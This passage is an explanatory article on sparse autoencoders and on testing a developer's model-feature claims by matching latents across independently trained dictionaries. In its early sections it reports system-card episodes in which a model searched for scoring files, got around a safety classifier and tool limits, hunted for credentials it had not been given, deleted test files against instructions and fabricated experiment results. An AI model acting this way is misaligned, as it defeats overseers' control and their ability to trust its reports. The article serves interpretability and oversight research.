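# Checking a developer's claim about a model feature by training a second sparse dictionary

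## What does a developer claim when it says a model has a feature?

In AI interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a piece of code being unsafe. Developers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's internal state from a few active units out of a large set. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used features found this way as evidence in its published safety assessments. An outside reviewer can check this evidence by training a second autoencoder on the same model and looking for the same feature there. How much the test could show depends on what the developer claimed, because "the model has a feature for X" can mean several different things.

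### Activations and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers called activations for every token, usually several thousand of them in a large model. We can treat this list as a vector h, an arrow in a space with one axis per number.

Interpreting h by asking what makes each of its numbers (its "neurons") go up mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is called superposition. A model has to represent far more properties than it has neurons, but most properties are absent from most text. Training therefore tends to give each property its own direction in the space, with the directions overlapping slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps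 do little harm as long as only a few properties are present at once. With this arrangement, each neuron's value is a sum of contributions from many properties.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sum. It works in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns h into a longer list z with one entry per latent, or unit of the autoencoder. Each row of W_enc is a latent's encoder vector, the pattern that the latent detects. The second step, the decoder, builds an approximation ĥ of the original activations. Each column of W_dec is a latent's decoder vector. The decoder multiplies each of these vectors by its latent's value in z, then adds the results and a constant to get ĥ. The full set of learned directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width.

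With more latents than neurons, h can be rebuilt in endless ways, nearly all of them meaningless. Sparsity is a useful constraint because it allows only a handful of latents to be active on any one token. Three ways of imposing it are common.

The oldest uses a ReLU for σ, which turns negative values into zero, and trains the network to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total activation. The decoder vectors need a fixed length here, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making z tiny and the decoder vectors huge. The penalty also always makes the latents a little too low. For a single latent with a decoder vector of length one and a correct value of a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2.

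A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest values for each token, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets values below it to zero. The JumpReLU penalty counts the active latents, regardless of how large their values are.

In all three types, nobody specifies which properties the network should learn. Training produces a numbered list of vectors. A person or another model then names each latent by examining where it fires.

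### One token through a toy dictionary

Suppose a model has three neurons and a reviewer has a dictionary of five named latents. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, each encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and the biases are zero except where the table gives a value. The token is "password" in a Python script, and its activations are h = (2.1, 1.7, 2.4).

| Latent | Decoder vector | Encoder score | ReLU, bias −1.8 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 |
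| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secret credential | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.94 | 1.14 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| question | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| legal text | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of "secret credential" is 0 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 2.94. TopK keeps only that latent and "code", and the decoder adds 2.10 × (1, 0, 0) to 2.94 × (0, 0.6, 0.8). The result is (2.10, 1.76, 2.35), very close to h.

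"French" scores 1.70, although the token has nothing to do with French, because its direction overlaps with that of "secret credential". Both use the second neuron, and someone who looked only at that neuron would see 1.7 and couldn't tell a password from a French sentence. A plain ReLU with no bias would keep the spurious 1.70, and the reconstruction would then put the second neuron at about 3.5, twice its true value. A bias of −1.8 sets "French" to zero but also lowers the two correct latents, which shrinks the reconstruction to (0.30, 0.68, 0.91). The trade-off is milder in real ReLU autoencoders because their encoder vectors can differ from their decoder vectors, but their tendency towards low values was one of the reasons for moving to the other two types.

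A developer could now report that a "secret credential" feature is active on this token. The dictionary supplied a vector and the number 2.94, and whoever read the examples added the label "secret credential".

### The features reported for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, contains a fairly extensive set of feature reports. A system card describes a model and the safety tests its developer ran. Anthropic decided against releasing the model generally, largely because of its cybersecurity abilities, and gave it to selected partners for defensive work.

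Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The model was a snapshot (a saved version) from post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a general text predictor into an assistant. The card's section on model internals gives no width, seed or sparsity rule, so a reader cannot tell which of the three types of autoencoder this was. The methods describe a single autoencoder, but a later passage refers to "our SAEs". Anthropic also ran its analyses on various early versions of the model and warns that the behaviours may not be representative of the final version.

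Anthropic selected features for the analysis in several ways. It began with a list of concepts, among them reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to identify the corresponding latents. Staff then added notable features they had found while reading individual transcripts. They sometimes also used gradients to estimate which latents had contributed most to an output.

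Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest value that each feature in this set reached on each transcript. It flagged a transcript when that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic removed clusters where the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model merely reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. People reviewed the most concerning clusters that remained.

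That filter is sensible for monitoring, which is meant to find bad episodes. But it makes the published episodes a selected sample of the places where each latent fires. A "deception" latent could fire as readily on spy novels as on the model's own lies, and the published examples would still be striking after someone removed the spy novels.

The reports pair features with things the model did. A "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model looked for files on how its task would be scored. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" activated when it got around a limit on its tools. An "unsafe and risky code" feature appeared in an episode where the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes a feature for persisting after failure, one for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and a "reward-discovery" feature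 that activates on phrases like "jackpot".

Each featured episode has a transcript excerpt with the active tokens highlighted. Beside it, a panel for each latent lists its top-activating examples (the dataset passages where its activation was highest) and its top output effects (the tokens that its decoder vector most strongly promotes or suppresses as the next token). "Unsafe and risky code" also has a steering plot. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, and the plot shows how often the model continued its search and how often it refused at each steering strength.

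This is much more than a label. But top-activating examples come from the extreme end of a latent's range, and many latents look coherent there but much less coherent at the moderate values that make up most of their activity. This information also doesn't include the decoder vector, which an outsider would need to compare the latent directly with those in another dictionary.

### Five assertions under one phrase

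A report that a model "has" a feature may assert any of the following, and often more than one at once:

- Existence: the dictionary contains a latent with this direction.
- Firing: the latent is active on a described kind of input.
- Label: the name given to the latent correctly states what it represents.
- Effect: the latent's direction changes what the model does.
- Absence: no feature of a certain kind was active, or none turned up at all.

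A developer's claim that a model has a feature is interesting only if it means that someone else who trained a dictionary from scratch would find the same direction. The direction's presence in one dictionary shows little about the model, because every trained dictionary contains as many directions as its width, even one trained on random numbers.

Claims about when a latent fires are the easiest to test, provided the reviewer has the latent and some text to run it on. If a developer says a latent is active on phrases like "jackpot", the reviewer can count how many of its activations fit that description and how many fitting passages don't activate it. The published examples show whether strong activations fit the description, but give almost no evidence about how many fitting passages the latent misses.

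A safety argument depends more on a feature's label than on its activation, and the system card is uneven in how it handles labels. In one episode, a bug in the training environment had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The "guilt and shame" feature activated as the model considered doing this. Anthropic then writes of an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong", which claims much more than that the feature activated. A latent whose strongest examples are passages about guilt might track guilt, the vocabulary of apology, or any plan to depart from an instruction.

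In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model, and the model planned a way around it. Features for policy violation and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic concluded that these features track the fact that the model is circumventing a check, and do not show that it regards this as wrong. The evidence is similar to that in the earlier episode, but the interpretation is narrower, which I think is better practice.

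A claim that a feature affects behaviour needs support from an intervention, because a latent can fire reliably during a behaviour without contributing to it. Anthropic tested how a large panel of directions influenced a model's destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The panel included SAE features, but the three groups with reliable effects consisted of emotion and persona vectors. Anthropic made those vectors by contrasting the model's activations on chosen texts, without a sparse dictionary, so a reviewer's second dictionary would not test them directly. Anthropic also found that the same feature often influenced behaviour differently at different stages of post-training, so an effect measured on one snapshot may not hold for the model that the public or a partner receives.

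Absence claims are easy to overlook because they tend to appear as asides. The card has two useful examples. In the first, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. In the second, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. Anthropic also used the activation verbalizer here, a version of the model trained to describe a single token's activations in words. Its descriptions referred to grading on roughly a tenth of the tokens. Anthropic found no evidence of grader awareness with the sparse autoencoder, and suspected that its dictionaries "may simply not be large enough" to have learned the relevant feature.

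So the lack of activation was treated as evidence of innocence in one episode and as a defect of the dictionary in the other. This difference is partly defensible. In the database episode, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information activated strongly once the answer had appeared, so the dictionary contained latents that could have fired earlier but did not. In the grading episode, the dictionary more likely lacked a latent for the concept, in which case the lack of activation is not evidence about the model. A developer who reports that a feature was absent ought to show whether its latent was inactive or missing, ideally by identifying a latent for the concept and text on which it fires.

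### How current the practice is

Anthropic was already using SAE features before the Mythos Preview card. Its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them with activation oracles and attribution graphs as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

By September, Anthropic had changed its main instrument. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for the white-box analysis in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as it had for Claude Opus 5 in July. An NLA takes the activations at one token and produces an explanation in ordinary language. In its introduction to the method, Anthropic describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. The NLA closely resembles the activation verbalizer in the April card, and Anthropic had cautioned that the verbalizer may invent details.

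In the September analysis, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot. It used the NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. In one example of a pattern called "fabrication awareness", the model could not run code during a coding session but reported that one of its two game strategies had won decisively in its runs. The NLA's explanations at those tokens described the model as making up an experiment.

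A finding from an NLA is a different kind of finding from an SAE feature report. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of latents, each with a vector that other people can compare with the vectors in their own SAE. An NLA produces a new sentence for each token and has no decoder vector for "fabrication awareness". A reviewer could train a second NLA and compare the sentences, but the methods for matching latents would not apply.

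These cards document one company's choices, so they don't show that sparse autoencoders have gone out of use in safety reporting. Anthropic has also released more models since, including Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The feature claims in the earlier cards remain part of the published safety record for those models.

### Why a reviewer might want a separate dictionary

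For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the snapshot, trained the dictionary, wrote the list of concepts and selected the transcripts. A check on these choices is useful even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because anyone who searches a large dictionary for a latent that fits "strategic manipulation" will probably find one, and the transcripts where it fits best are the ones that end up in the report.

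The easiest check is to ask for the developer's own dictionary and run it on fresh text. A reviewer can then test the claims about when a latent fires, try rival labels and repeat the steering. But reusing the same dictionary can't show whether a latent is an accident of one training run, because the latent will be there either way. It also does little to test a claim that the model lacks a feature, because any feature the dictionary failed to learn will still be missing.

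A dictionary that the reviewer trains independently can, in principle, address both. The direction may turn up again without the developer's involvement, and the new dictionary might contain a latent for the concept the developer did not find. The reviewer can also search it for concepts that were not on the developer's list. However, dictionaries trained on the same model differ from one another, even when only the random seed changes. A reviewer will rarely find an exact copy of the developer's latent, and will often find several similar ones.

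## What should count as a match between two features?

The developer's and reviewer's dictionaries list their latents in unrelated orders, so latent 4,071 in one has no connection with latent 4,071 in the other. The reviewer therefore needs a rule for deciding which pairs represent the same feature. Some rules researchers use compare the latents' vectors, some compare the tokens on which the latents fire, and the most demanding compare how removing each latent affects the model. A pair can match under one rule but not another.

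### Comparing decoder vectors

The simplest rule uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The reviewer computes the cosine between the decoder vector of the developer's latent and every decoder vector in the new dictionary, and keeps the highest value. If that value reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, the pair is a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used this nearest-neighbour rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* to compare 96 dictionaries trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. The rule takes little compute and requires only one vector from the developer, but it doesn't account for when either latent fires.

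The share of latents that have a match depends on which dictionary one starts from. Suppose the developer's dictionary has two latents, D1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and D2 = (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the reviewer's has R1 = (1, 0, 0) and R2 = (0, 0, 1). Both of the developer's latents match R1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the developer's whole dictionary seems to have been recovered. If one starts from the reviewer's dictionary instead, only half the latents have a match, because R2 is perpendicular to both D1 and D2. A reviewer checking a developer's latent should start from the developer's dictionary and say so. For a general measure of overlap, it is better to average the results from both starting points, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does over the six ordered pairs from three seeds.

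One latent can also be the match for several others. In the example, R1 is the match for both D1 and D2, even though their cosine with each other is only 0.28. A one-to-one assignment prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find one, gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes the total cosine. Here it pairs one of the developer's latents with R1 and leaves the other with R2, at a cosine of 0.

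Maximizing total similarity can give a particular latent a worse partner. Say D1 has cosines of 0.80 with R1 and 0.75 with R2, while D2 has 0.78 and 0.10. The algorithm pairs D1 with R2, its second-best partner, and D2 with R1, because 0.75 + 0.78 is more than 0.80 + 0.10. It also finds a partner for every latent, including those with no real counterpart, so it still needs a similarity threshold.

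In practice, the two rules give mostly the same results. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one assignment, 97.8% of the latents that matched under either rule matched under both. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found that the choice made little difference to the share of latents with a match, although they consider the one-to-one method more principled. For a single claimed feature, the nearest neighbour seems the better starting point, because the reviewer wants to know whether this latent has a counterpart, and the total over thousands of others doesn't matter for that. One-to-one assignment also requires the developer's entire dictionary.

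Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Checking the encoder helps because two latents can write the same direction but detect different things. The extra condition was fairly mild in the dictionaries they examined most closely, which were trained on the small open language model Pythia 160M, because the encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated.

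That doesn't hold everywhere. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained dictionaries on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one common set-up, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7 in another seed's dictionary, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. Depending on the rule, someone could report that about half of the latents reappear or that almost none do. MNIST is a toy case, but it shows why a reappearance figure means little unless the matching rule is reported with it.

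### Averages over a whole dictionary

Many papers summarise the agreement between two dictionaries in one number. The older score is the mean maximum cosine, which averages each latent's best match:

(1/F) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here F is the width, and a and b are the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, the score depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. In the example with D1 and D2, it is 0.8 starting from the developer's dictionary and 0.4 starting from the reviewer's.

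Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It averages over the best one-to-one assignment π:

PW-MCC = (1/F) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

Taking the absolute value of the cosine similarity between two decoder vectors discards its sign, so a cosine of −0.9 counts as 0.9. This is reasonable in the general theory of dictionaries, where coefficients can be negative. But the latents of most sparse autoencoders are never negative, so two latents with opposite decoder vectors push the model in opposite directions. A reviewer checking a safety claim should therefore keep the sign.

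The name "MCC" can also be confusing, because *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different quantity, the mean correlation between the latents' activations.

An average score cannot settle a claim about one feature. Song and colleagues obtained an average of roughly 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. That average could result from every latent having a partner at 0.80, or from three quarters having a perfect copy and the rest having a partner at 0.2. Paulo and Belrose found a distribution more like the second, with a cluster of close pairs and a cluster of nearly unrelated ones. A developer's "strategic manipulation" latent could be in either cluster.

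A low average doesn't show that a feature is missing either. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The dictionaries recovered the true features well, scoring 0.95 against them, but scored only 0.77 against each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

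### The threshold of 0.7

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 has no special geometric meaning. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the two vectors. If both vectors have length one, a developer's vector that just meets the threshold has a component of length 0.7 along the reviewer's vector. This component accounts for 49% of its squared length, and the other 51% comes from the component perpendicular to the reviewer's vector.

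Matching at this threshold is also not transitive. Suppose latents a and b each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third latent c. We can write

a = 0.7c + 0.714u

b = 0.7c + 0.714v

where u and v are vectors of length one, perpendicular to c. The cosine between a and b is then 0.49 + 0.51(u · v). If u and v are opposite, it is −0.02, so two latents that both match c can be essentially unrelated. If u and v have nothing to do with each other, which is the more typical case in a space with many dimensions, the cosine is 0.49 and the pair still fails. To guarantee that a and b match at 0.7, each would need a cosine of about 0.92 with c.

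A reviewer with several dictionaries therefore needs to compare the developer's vector directly with the latents in each one. Matching the developer's latent to one in the first dictionary, and then matching that one to a latent in the second, doesn't show that the feature appeared in both.

Experiments provide the best support for a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's pairs fell into two clusters with fairly few in between, so moving the threshold a little would reclassify few of them. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one left fewer latents reappearing but did not change which types of autoencoder were more stable than others. So 0.7 works tolerably well for counting matches across thousands of latents.

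A latent whose best match has a cosine similarity of 0.72 counts as matched at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of latents that match at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For a single latent, reporting the cosine itself is even simpler.

Paulo and Belrose give examples of how closely two latents match in meaning at different values. In a pair at 0.97, machine-written explanations described both latents as responding to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair at 0.75, both responded to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. But below 0.7 they deliberately picked pairs in which one latent had a good explanation and the other a poor one, so the change in meaning is probably less clean than it looks in these examples.

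### What chance alone would produce

A cosine is hard to judge without a null baseline, the score that the same rule gives when there is no real correspondence to find. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 768, the size of GPT-2's activations, that is about 0.04. However, the nearest-neighbour rule picks the best of F candidates, and the best of many random draws is well above the average. For large d it is roughly

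√(2 ln F / d)

With F = 16,384 and d = 768, this gives 0.16. The formula runs slightly high, and a finer approximation gives about 0.14. Dictionary width has little effect, since even a million latents would raise the figure only to 0.19. Chance therefore can't explain a match at 0.7 in a space of this size.

In few dimensions, a high cosine can easily arise by chance. The toy model from the previous section had three neurons and a dictionary of five latents. In three dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The chance that one random latent has a cosine below 0.7 is therefore 0.85, and the chance that all five do is 0.85⁵, or 0.44. A dictionary of five random directions would appear to confirm the "secret credential" latent 56% of the time, and its best cosine would average 0.67.

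The three-neuron example matters for large models too, because the closeness of chance matches depends on how many dimensions the decoder vectors actually spread over. If a family of related latents lies in a small part of the activation space, chance matches within that family will be much closer than the full value of d suggests.

A shared offset can also inflate cosines. Activations in language models often have a large average component, so vectors that stay close to the data all point partly in the same direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped Pythia activations into clusters and measured the cosines between the cluster centres. The average cosine was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. Trained decoder vectors may share less of this direction than cluster centres do, but a reviewer should still subtract the mean before training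 and check for a common component afterwards.

A more realistic null can start from the trained dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two Pythia dictionaries. Rotation preserves every angle within the dictionary, so any tight bunches of latents remain, but it destroys the correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pairing reached 0.7.

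A rotation would not expose a shared offset, though, because it also turns the rotated dictionary's offset in a different direction. To check for a shared offset, the reviewer can compare the developer's latent with deliberately wrong partners from the unrotated dictionary. Lim and colleagues did something similar when they suspected that a threshold of 0.7 was too strict for their least sparse dictionaries, in which 256 latents were active on each token. They computed each latent's highest similarity to several random others and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The share of latents with a match rose from at most 4.4% to at most 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% in their sparser dictionaries. By construction, about one chance comparison in twenty passes such a threshold, which is acceptable in a survey of thousands of latents but rather lenient for a single disputed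 one.

The null baseline also has to repeat whatever search the real comparison used. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports an average matched cosine of 0.724 alongside a random baseline of 0.034, which is much more informative than 0.724 alone. But that baseline draws its candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity, so it is lower than the score the best match would reach by chance.

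*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) makes the clearest case for null baselines. It compares every stability score with the value for random dictionaries. In runs with limited computing power on a stored set of activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between decoder vectors from different seeds stayed within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised this similarity, while agreement in activations and function lagged behind.

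This could mislead a reviewer on a small budget, who might stop training once the reconstruction error levels off, find no match, and conclude that the developer's claim is wrong. The reviewer can detect the problem by checking whether the latents in two of their own dictionaries match each other better than the null. If they barely do, a failure to match the developer's latent is to be expected.

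### Comparing when the latents fire

A reviewer can compare the two latents' activations instead of their vectors, by running both dictionaries on the same text, which neither was trained on, and recording each latent's value at every token. The correlation between the two lists of values shows whether the latents rise and fall together. This comparison is closer to what most developers publish, since a claim that a feature was active is a claim about tokens.

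Lim and colleagues used activation correlation to check decoder matching. A latent in a crowded part of the dictionary might reach a decoder similarity of 0.7 with a neighbouring direction instead of its true counterpart, in which case the two latents would fire on different tokens. For latents that had a match in every other seed, the median correlation with the matched latent was 0.90. It was at most 0.03 with the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, or a random latent that fired about as often. Agreement was slightly higher in the most crowded regions (0.95) than in the least crowded (0.87).

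This is good evidence that decoder matches usually identified the right latent in those dictionaries. However, the models were small, every run saw the training data in the same order, and a median gives little information about the worst pairs. A reviewer should still run the check on the latent at issue.

Overlap of firing, a cruder measure, is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.4% of tokens would have an overlap of about 0.2%. An overlap of 30% is therefore far above chance, even though it means that on most of the tokens where either latent fires, the other does not.

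Correlation and overlap can also give different results. A few very strong activations can dominate a correlation, while overlap gives a barely active token the same weight as the strongest one. Two latents that agree on their top examples but differ at moderate values will have a high correlation and a low overlap. Published examples tend to be among the strongest activations, so both measures are worth computing.

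Both measures depend on the text used. In a collection of court judgments, a latent for legal vocabulary and a latent for formal tone would fire together constantly, and only other kinds of text would separate them. The text may also contain too few examples of a rare feature. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because statistics on so few activations are unreliable. A latent for getting around a security check might well fall below that threshold on ordinary web text, so the reviewer would have to supply passages where the feature should appear, along with similar passages where it shouldn't.

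Two features can have similar directions but different activations. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions and the strength of each one in every example. For ReLU autoencoders with about 6,000 latents, the decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, but the latents' values had a correlation of only 0.78 with the true values. When the researchers kept the decoder but calculated the best values for each input separately instead of using the encoder, the correlation rose to 0.96. This shows that the decoder was nearly right and the encoder was estimating the values poorly. When a reviewer compares activations from two dictionaries, different errors in the two encoders could make a shared feature look less shared than it is.

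*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. The method represents each latent as the set of activation vectors on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires, and measures how far one set would have to move to become the other. Cao, Do and Thai developed the method to compare latents from different layers, where decoder vectors are not directly comparable. It could help a reviewer who had to use a different layer from the developer's.

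### Comparing what the latents do

If a developer claims that a feature affects behaviour, the natural comparison is between the effects of the two latents. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares them by ablation, which means subtracting a latent's contribution from the activations and letting the rest of the model run on what remains. Li ablated a latent from one dictionary, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ₁ and δ₂:

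output error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

The experiments used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings with 2,560 matched pairs each. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, the standard threshold. Among pairs that met both conditions, 59%, 79% and 89% passed, so the threshold alone would have accepted many pairs with different effects.

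Li's controls suggest that the test is hard to pass by accident. When Li reassigned the matches at random among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. In another control, Li copied a dictionary and kept every decoder vector in place but moved the encoder vectors to different latents. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

A cheaper test compares the two contributions at the layer where the dictionaries were trained, without running the rest of the model. If the decoder vectors have length one, the error at that layer is

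1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Some hypothetical pairs show how the three quantities interact:

| Pair | c | ρ | r | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close in every respect | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.16 | yes |
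| Same direction and tokens, half the strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 | just |
| Fairly close in every respect | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.38 | no |
| Direction at the usual threshold, identical firing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.51 | no |
| Same direction, mostly different tokens | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.80 | no |

The fourth row shows the lowest error possible for a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, and that minimum is 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 and perfect agreement in firing, the minimum is 0.51, which is the unshared squared length from before. For an error of 0.25 or less, cρ has to be at least 0.87. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict the outcome of the output test, the decoder threshold was 0.96.

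The layer comparison wrongly predicted the full test's outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine thresholds. Li used new images to retest eight pairs on which the two tests had consistently disagreed, and the tests still disagreed on one. That pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, so a small difference at one layer can grow as later layers process it.

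These results come from image models, and a reviewer of a language model would care less about the total change in output than about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model keeps searching for credentials. The pass rate also depends on the chosen bound of 0.25. In the setting where 12% of pairs passed, a bound of 0.1 would have given 7.5% and a bound of 0.5 would have given 16%. Li fixed the bound before running the main experiments, so it could not be chosen to suit their results.

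A related test, substitution, replaces the first latent's contribution with the second's and checks whether the model behaves as it did originally. The layer error above measures how much this would disturb the layer itself. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript, uses both ablation effects and substitution tests to evaluate cosine matching and optimal-transport matching. This is the right approach because it treats cosine as a predictor that takes little compute and tests how well it predicts function.

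### Matching a group of latents or a subspace

Sometimes no single latent in the second dictionary corresponds to the developer's, but a group of them does. Li tested two ways of building a replacement from a group. One added up to eight latents, choosing at each step the one that brought the total closest to the original contribution. The other fitted a weighted sum over the entire second dictionary. Neither added many passes. In the setting with the most passes, the totals were 1,795 and 1,852, compared with 1,790 for single matches. Among pairs that had failed to reach 0.7 on both cosines, the weighted sum made at most 11 pass in any setting. So most of the failures in these experiments were not cases where a latent had simply split into a few others. However, the dictionaries in each setting were equally wide, and groups matter more when the reviewer's dictionary is wider than the developer's.

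A looser rule compares subspaces, the sets of directions that groups of decoder vectors can produce in combination. Gerasimov and colleagues took a group of latents from one dictionary and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the group's squared length. They then measured how much of the corresponding group in a dictionary trained with another seed those directions captured. Two groups can agree by this measure even when their individual latents don't match under any single-latent rule.

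A criterion based on lying mostly within a subspace is also easy to satisfy. On average, a random subspace with r of the d available dimensions captures r/d of any vector's squared length. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, the latents that almost never reappeared had an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length. Showing that a developer's latent lies mostly within such a region would therefore provide almost no information about that latent in particular.

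Even in a small subspace, two sets of latents can match perfectly as subspaces without one being able to replace the other. For example, if a developer's latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a reviewer's point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both pairs span the same plane. The reviewer's dictionary can produce (1, 0) by adding its two latents in equal amounts, but to produce (0, 1) it would have to subtract the second from the first, which is impossible if latents can't take negative values.

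### Choosing a rule for a particular claim

What counts as a match depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a certain direction exists, the relevant evidence is a decoder cosine far above a suitable null, and the reviewer should report the cosine itself. If the claim is that a feature was active in some episode, the two latents also need to fire together on text like that in the episode. A pair with a cosine of 0.75 and closely matching activations could support this claim, although it would fail Li's layer test. If the claim is that the feature drives a behaviour, the only direct comparison is to intervene with both latents and compare the effects on that behaviour.

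A subspace match is too weak to confirm any of these claims for a single latent, but it can be a reason to look for a group of latents that reproduces the developer's latent.

The reviewer should write down the matching rule, the threshold and the null before looking at the developer's latent in the new dictionary. With this many rules available, a reviewer who chose afterwards could justify either accepting or rejecting a match for almost any latent.

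## How often does a feature reappear when only the seed changes?

When two TopK dictionaries differ only in their seed (the number that fixes their random starting weights), usually 30% to 85% of the latents in one have a match in the other. Much of that range comes from differences in the models, autoencoder settings and matching rules. These figures are averages, and some latents reappear in nearly every run while others reappear in almost none.

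### Two dictionaries, then nine

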